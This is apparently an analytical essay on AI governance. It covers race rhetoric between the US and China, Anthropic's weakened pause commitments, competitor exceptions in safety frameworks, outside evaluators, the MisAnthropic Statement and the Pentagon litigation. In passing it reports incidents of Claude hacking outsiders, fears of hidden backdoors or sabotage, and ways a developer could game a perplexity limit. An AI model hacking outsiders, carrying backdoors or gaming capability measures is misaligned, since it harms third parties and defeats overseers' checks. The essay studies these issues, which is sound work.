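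The Chinese alternative also serves its sponsor. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular open models, and they gain users and influence when other countries adopt them. The new organisation operates outside the UN system, although the action plan called the UN the main channel. The emphasis on sovereignty also protects governments that use AI to censor and monitor their citizens. Self-interest therefore can't discredit American standards without also discrediting Chinese ones.

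### Talking a race into existence

The scholarly criticism began with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), who warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that either an actual AI race or merely describing AI as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They wrote in November 2017, a few months after China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, so the talk of a race had some basis from the start.

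The process they feared works like this:

1. Officials or companies in one country say that a rival is racing recklessly towards a decisive technology.
2. Their own government removes safeguards and spends more, so as not to lose.
3. The rival sees this, concludes that it is in danger, and speeds up.
4. Its response seems to confirm the original warning, even if the warning was false when people first made it.

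In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the United States had already taken the first two steps. He wrote that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces another passage, in which he said that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was mainly between American companies.

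Reasonable evidence supports this view of the Chinese government. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not tried to concentrate computing power in a single project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of its influential advisers did not expect AGI soon.

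This evidence has limits. Several of these accounts come from overlapping groups of researchers, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped write the study behind Transformer's article. Governments do not always announce strategic programmes, and Abiri notes that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and changes to rules. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously seem to be racing, "at any rate in public". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, even if their government has other priorities.

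The argument also applies to only part of the third view. A company can copy a competitor's model or release one with weak safeguards whether or not its government is racing. Evidence about China's five-year plan therefore cannot rebut CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

### The race as a reason to drop rules at home

The scholars have much better evidence that Americans use the race to argue against regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan. In that submission, the company used the rivalry to support every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules. When Trump postponed the testing order in May 2026, he said America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way.

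Anthropic also uses the race in its arguments. Abiri quotes its 2025 submission, in which the company praised efforts to strengthen American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei argued that selling chips to China was a greater danger to American leadership than state regulation. He used the rivalry to support a restriction, whereas OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz used it to oppose one.

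China's AI regulations are even used as an argument against regulation in the US. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, Rijul Gupta, advising senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Other witnesses and lobbyists say that rules would let an unregulated China pull ahead. Speakers give Congress the same advice whether they describe China as regulated or unregulated, which suggests that some of them settled on the advice before deciding how to describe China.

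Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which governments give up safety rules in the hope that a technological lead will protect them better. He says it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects.

**The lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That gap measures which chatbot's answers people preferred, so it is weak evidence about dangerous abilities. The best American models were still well ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking in 2026. But if Chinese companies caught up by distilling American models, as the US government alleges, stricter security rules for American developers would protect the lead better than looser ones.

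Some rules would slow AI companies down more than others. A requirement to publish a safety framework would probably delay a large developer very little, while a long compulsory review before each release could delay it by months. Abiri argues that clear rules can also reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites environmental standards that encouraged carmakers to innovate, though this is only an analogy.

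Abiri thinks that deregulating AI to move faster would leave the United States more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. A lead over China does not protect Americans from an accident at an American company. Supporters of racing reply that a lead gives the leader time for safety work, but that helps only if the leader uses the time that way.

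It is less clear that American rhetoric has made China race. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai had said the American plan made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators dropped a proposal for blanket licensing of chatbots in 2023, though they kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Both are consistent with the scholars' theory, but China also had domestic economic reasons to help its AI companies. Rendall and colleagues describe a Chinese race as a future possibility.

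### When a self-interested accuser is right

None of these criticisms shows that an accusation is false. A company may denounce a competitor for commercial reasons and still have the facts right. What self-interest does affect is how much to believe an accuser who offers no other evidence. In probability theory, the odds that a developer is reckless, after an accusation, are:

odds before × (chance of the accusation if the developer is reckless ÷ chance of it if the developer is careful)

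Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is reckless. A competitor would accuse a reckless developer 90% of the time, but would also accuse a careful one 60% of the time, so its accusation raises the probability only to 39%. A failing result from an independent tester who fails 90% of reckless developers and 10% of careful ones would raise it to 79%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. If a competitor would make the accusation whether or not the developer was reckless, the accusation is not evidence either way.

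The following evidence would help to tell an accurate label from one that merely suits the accuser.

| Question | Reason to accept the label | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the standard general? | The accuser applies it to itself and its friends | It covers only competitors or rival states |
| Can others check the facts? | Independent testers get similar results | Only the accuser has the records |
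| Does the accuser pay a price? | It gives up revenue or accepts the same limits | It gains customers, contracts or looser rules |
| Does the remedy fit the offence? | It targets the harmful conduct | It also hits careful developers |
| Can the target clear its name? | The accuser drops the label when the conduct changes | The label stays whatever the target does |

Whether a particular charge is true depends only on the facts. The other questions help show whether the accuser cares about the conduct or is using it as a pretext. A label can be both accurate and self-serving. The Commerce Department had an obvious interest in finding DeepSeek's models unsafe, but outside researchers reached similar results. Anthropic could strengthen its distillation charges by letting an examiner with no stake in the dispute, perhaps from a third country, inspect the account data.

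The most useful evidence that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture would be internal documents showing that it expected a rule to hurt competitors and supported the rule for that reason. Its support for exempting small companies is evidence against this. Evidence that China is racing recklessly to superintelligence would include a state project that gathered chips from several companies, official targets for AGI, or orders to skip safety tests. If such evidence appeared, the accusation would be right even though American AI companies would profit from it.

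## Are the standards definite enough for anyone to be found in breach?

An accuser's motives matter much less if the developer plainly broke a rule. To show this, the accuser needs a rule that stays the same long enough to compare the developer's conduct with it. If the rule applies only to models above some level of ability, someone must be able to measure that level. The accuser also needs the facts, most of which the developer holds. Current standards meet these conditions fairly well for procedures, such as publishing a report on time, but much less well for whether a developer should have stopped training a dangerous model.

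### What Anthropic promised about pausing

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if stated safeguards are not in place. Anthropic made the best-known one in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026.

The last version before the change was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic designed the third level, ASL-3, to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model and users from getting serious help with weapons. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic had not finished implementing it, the company would "pause training" of any model at least as capable. It would also withdraw a model it could not protect against misuse, and delete one it could not protect against theft. Anthropic expected to take these steps rarely, because it could first use temporary measures that gave the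 same protection.

Two footnotes weakened the promise. One allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed, or was about to develop, a dangerous ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The other footnote let the chief executive or the official in charge of the policy decide what any unintentionally ambiguous passage meant.

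Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed most of this.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A careless competitor | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic need not delay |
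| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | First threshold: a model that can do all the work of a junior remote researcher | Single threshold: a model that can double the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Summaries of safety reports when it releases a model | An overall risk report every three to six months, and published safety goals |

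The two situations concern models able to double the pace of progress. Anthropic must delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, since it can then wait without falling behind. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's safeguards are worse. Neither rule covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, when pausing has the greatest downside. To prove a breach, an outsider would also have to show what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models.

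In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Because this does not commit Anthropic to pausing, the company would not breach it by choosing to continue. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth version in less than five months. Most of the later changes were small, and one strengthened outside review, but anyone alleging a breach would first have to check which version applied at the time.

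Anthropic (2026) mainly attributed the February revision to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness instead. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

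In its 2026 text, Anthropic also described the old policy as firmer than it was. It said it had promised to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but the old policy's footnote about careless competitors had allowed for cases where other developers did not.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this footnote had always made the pause conditional, although Anthropic let people believe it was binding. They disliked the revision at first, worrying that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying report. They changed their minds largely because the new risk reports and published safety goals make Anthropic more open about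 its models and plans. The lost promise also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Another of Anthropic's reasons for the revision was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

An honest weak promise is probably better than a strong one that nobody expects the company to keep. But the revision also removed the clearest test outsiders had, which was whether Anthropic was training a stronger model before its security was ready.

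### Similar exceptions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers had already made their promises depend on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stricter than the competitor's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

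Meta's first framework, also published in February 2025, included a comparison of this kind. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk, but the risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If people could cause the same catastrophe with a competitor's model, Meta could argue that its own did not pose a critical risk.

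Each exception is reasonable for a company that fears being the only one to stop, but together they mean that a single careless developer could release several others from their promises. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls the result a vicious cycle where weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken them further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

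California's SB 53 makes a company liable for violating its own published framework, but Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who criticised Anthropic's record in October, says this document is weaker than Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Proof that Anthropic had broken the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not be enough to show that it had broken the law. A prosecutor would need to show that Anthropic had broken a matching promise in the compliance framework or made a false public statement.

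### How well companies keep the promises they have made

Companies can be found in breach of a rule when it is definite. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

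In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Two months later it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, so under the old promise it would soon have had to define the tests for the next level. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. This is plausible, but the change removed a deadline that outsiders could have checked.

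The most systematic study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers older promises. It scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. (Apple had joined the original fifteen in 2024.) The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

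A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons to say little about it, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They support the complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept their promises, but they do not show that eleven companies broke them.

A company can also do well on compliance by promising little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore graded the content of twelve safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. The frameworks therefore fall far short of practice in those industries, but the low scores are not evidence of a breach, because no company had promised to meet the criteria.

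Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, go further and argue that a company could follow all its own rules and still cause a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986:

1. On earlier flights, engineers saw damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets.
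2. The shuttles returned safely, so managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.
3. The launch schedule slipped, and the burden of proof shifted. Engineers who wanted a delay now had to prove that a launch was unsafe.
4. On the eve of the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies, which compete to release models and tend to treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. They also compare safety frameworks to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. AI developers write their own policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

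The comparison helps explain why a finding of breach may come too late. If managers relax a rule a little each time it becomes inconvenient, no single decision looks like a violation. Anthropic's longer testing interval could be a small example, though a better test every six months may be more useful than a hurried one every three. Barkett and colleagues chose their three main cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and all three ended in accidents. They accept that such cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. Their evidence on AI companies is also less direct than the evidence on Challenger and Boeing, where investigators had access to internal records.

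### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Anthropic found the capability thresholds in its own policy "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

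The threshold for automated AI research caused similar trouble. Two weeks before the February revision, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of a junior remote researcher. It admitted that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had promised that, for any model over this threshold, it would produce a detailed case that it had made the risks of misaligned goals acceptable. The new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this promise, though it recommends that the whole industry produce a similar case.

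The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This sounds more exact than it is. In its 2025 policy Anthropic had measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better methods as though they were extra computing power. It estimated the average yearly growth as follows:

4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (more efficient algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

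Two years of progress in one would then be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase. But the last factor, 3, was an informal estimate. If it were 2, yearly growth would be about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold, roughly half as high. A company and its critics could therefore reason honestly from the same data and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also had to clarify within six weeks that it meant twice the progress in AI abilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers.

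### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a measure with less room for judgement. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability.

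To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if each token had four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a score that no model could go below without agreed safeguards.

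The measure is useful for establishing a breach because it takes little computation, gives a single number and does not require experts to judge the model's answers. Developers would have to use the same secret test text and allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, but these problems are solvable.

Kaplan answered on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore keep making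 its model more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. It could also train the model to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its other abilities.

Kaplan's objections are serious because the most useful recent models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It is also hard to tell from perplexity how far a model exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, though people were far better at most other intellectual work. Perplexity might still serve as one of several warning signs, since a company that trained a much larger model would struggle to hide the improvement from every test.

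MIRI's proposed limit on training operations has a similar weakness, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of operations. Thresholds based on what a model can do to the world are closer to the danger, but companies have not found a reliable way to measure whether a model has crossed them. A workable rule would probably need to combine the two. For instance, regulators could use perplexity or computing power to decide which models outsiders must examine, and the examiners would judge how dangerous those models are.

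### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Examiners need access, and in the autumn of 2026 two leading companies began to give them more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

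OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining models' behaviour, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Each of the four has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

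This is much better than relying on a company's own summary. An evaluator inside the company can compare what managers wrote with what engineers did, and would have a good chance of noticing that a promised safeguard did not exist. Evaluators can also disagree publicly with the company. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report, although it agreed that the risk was low.

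METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, so comparing them to bank examiners goes too far. Examiners work for a government, and a bank cannot refuse them. An agreed scope can also leave out the part of the company where a breach occurs, and a redaction can remove the fact that would prove it.

Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses the problem of redaction. In a full external review, the reviewer sees an almost complete version of the risk report and says publicly whether the redactions were justified and whether they concealed anything important to a disagreement, so readers would at least know that something was missing. But Anthropic originally had to commission such a review only if a report covered a model able to double the pace of progress and was "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's own leaders or trustees decided whether the redactions were significant.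 Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

The policy also provides for an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This is the closest the policy comes to a formal finding of breach. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that Anthropic published a report late but not that it should have delayed a model. Barkett and colleagues would prefer evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or money, and who publish their findings in full, as American air accident investigators do.

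### The MisAnthropic Statement

The most prominent recent accusation against a single developer attracted many signatories without relying on a definite rule. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

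The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed, including the founder of PauseAI, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed development up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Some signatories have a commercial interest, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company.

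The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the Statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three charges in the announcement.

**Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while promoting it to investors.** This is an objection to the company's strategy, as its policy calls for stronger security, monitoring and reporting once a model can greatly speed up AI research but does not forbid building one. Calvin had made a similar complaint in October, citing Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

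Dario Amodei replied to Calvin that these were ordinary business decisions, and that his "race to the top" works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. Other developers did copy Anthropic's framework and some of its protections against biological weapons, which is some evidence for this. But if Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to have influence, it can hardly set an example of stopping. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of MIRI, who signed the Statement, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because competitors would do so less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does must make every effort to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

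**Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause.** This charge is accurate, and it concerns a changed rule. Anthropic itself says it can no longer make the commitment alone. The Statement claims that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges, which is unfair as a description of the February revision. Anthropic announced that revision and explained it at length, and Kaplan discussed it with TIME. Amodei defended it in October as necessary for flexibility. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards and kept the existing ones at full strength.

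The signatories could have made a stronger charge by citing Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below an intolerable level. Anthropic's 2026 policy allows for the possibility that it will decide to continue when the risk from the industry's models is high, partly because its own models add little to the total. If it did so with a model whose risks it had called intolerable, it would break the Seoul promise. Until then, a critic can say only that Anthropic has prepared to break it. Anthropic could also reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own limit.

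**Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.** Lobbying breaks no rule either, so this is another objection to strategy. The record is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, but Calvin complained that Anthropic's draft federal bill would have made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. People with opposite views can endorse the Statement's phrase "self-serving regulation", because a campaigner for a pause can take it to mean rules that are too weak, and an opponent of regulation can take it to mean rules that burden Anthropic's competitors.

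Another of Calvin's complaints is closer to an allegation of a breach. He said Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as resulting from misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter. An investigator with access to the records could establish whether a company's account of a safety incident was misleading, because that is a question of fact, unlike whether the company is reckless. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

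None of the three charges alleges that Anthropic broke a rule in force at the time. The Statement may still be right, because a company can behave recklessly within its own rules, especially if it can rewrite them. But readers have to judge Anthropic's strategy for themselves rather than rely on the signatories to have found a violation.

The accusation about branding is easier to assess. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. A reader could easily have taken this to mean that the company still had a general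 commitment to pause.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks the branding was misleading from the start. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic had always focused on future catastrophes and given too little attention to present harms, such as chatbot errors. By her standard, Anthropic would not have been a safe company under the old policy either. Anthropic's claim about its safeguards is relative to other developers, and may well be right. But Mowshowitz thinks a developer can be the best available and still not be good enough. The Statement calls the company unsafe in absolute terms without saying what a safe one would have to do.

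## Who has the authority to judge a developer?

The campaigners thought Anthropic took too many risks. Eight months before their MisAnthropic Statement, the US government had penalised the company over two restrictions that it kept because it considered them responsible. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to the restrictions and, unlike the campaigners, could back its judgement with a legal ban.

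### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those two restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

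That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The dispute then escalated quickly:

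- **24 February:** Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but gave him three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access.
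- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal determination. Anthropic received a letter about it the next day, with 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

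Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, from selling computing power to Anthropic. The formal determination was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive systems, directly or through contractors.

The government put its reasons in writing after the announcement. Its entire rationale is in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, finished on 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

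### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that Lawfare describes as rarely used. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either before this case. Anthropic is also the first American company to receive such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
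| Origin | A 2010 law about attacks on military systems through foreign suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute, though the Secretary must notify Congress | Required beforehand, or afterwards if the need is urgent |
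| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws also require the Secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under § 4713, Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March.

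The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Lin suspended the government's actions, finding that Anthropic would probably win. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under § 4713. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

### Judge Lin's ruling

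Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In court, the government largely abandoned this claim. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

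Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record described any less intrusive measure the Pentagon had considered. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

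Lin based much of her reasoning about motive on the government's conduct. The government had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. It kept negotiating after the designation, and from April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency reportedly began to use. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage and called the designation an "empty invocation of national security".

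### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a current overseas operation. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed.

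Anthropic replied that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, not an American supplier with openly stated terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the majority's answer. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

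Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had told Anthropic's lawyer, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In her dissent, she read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

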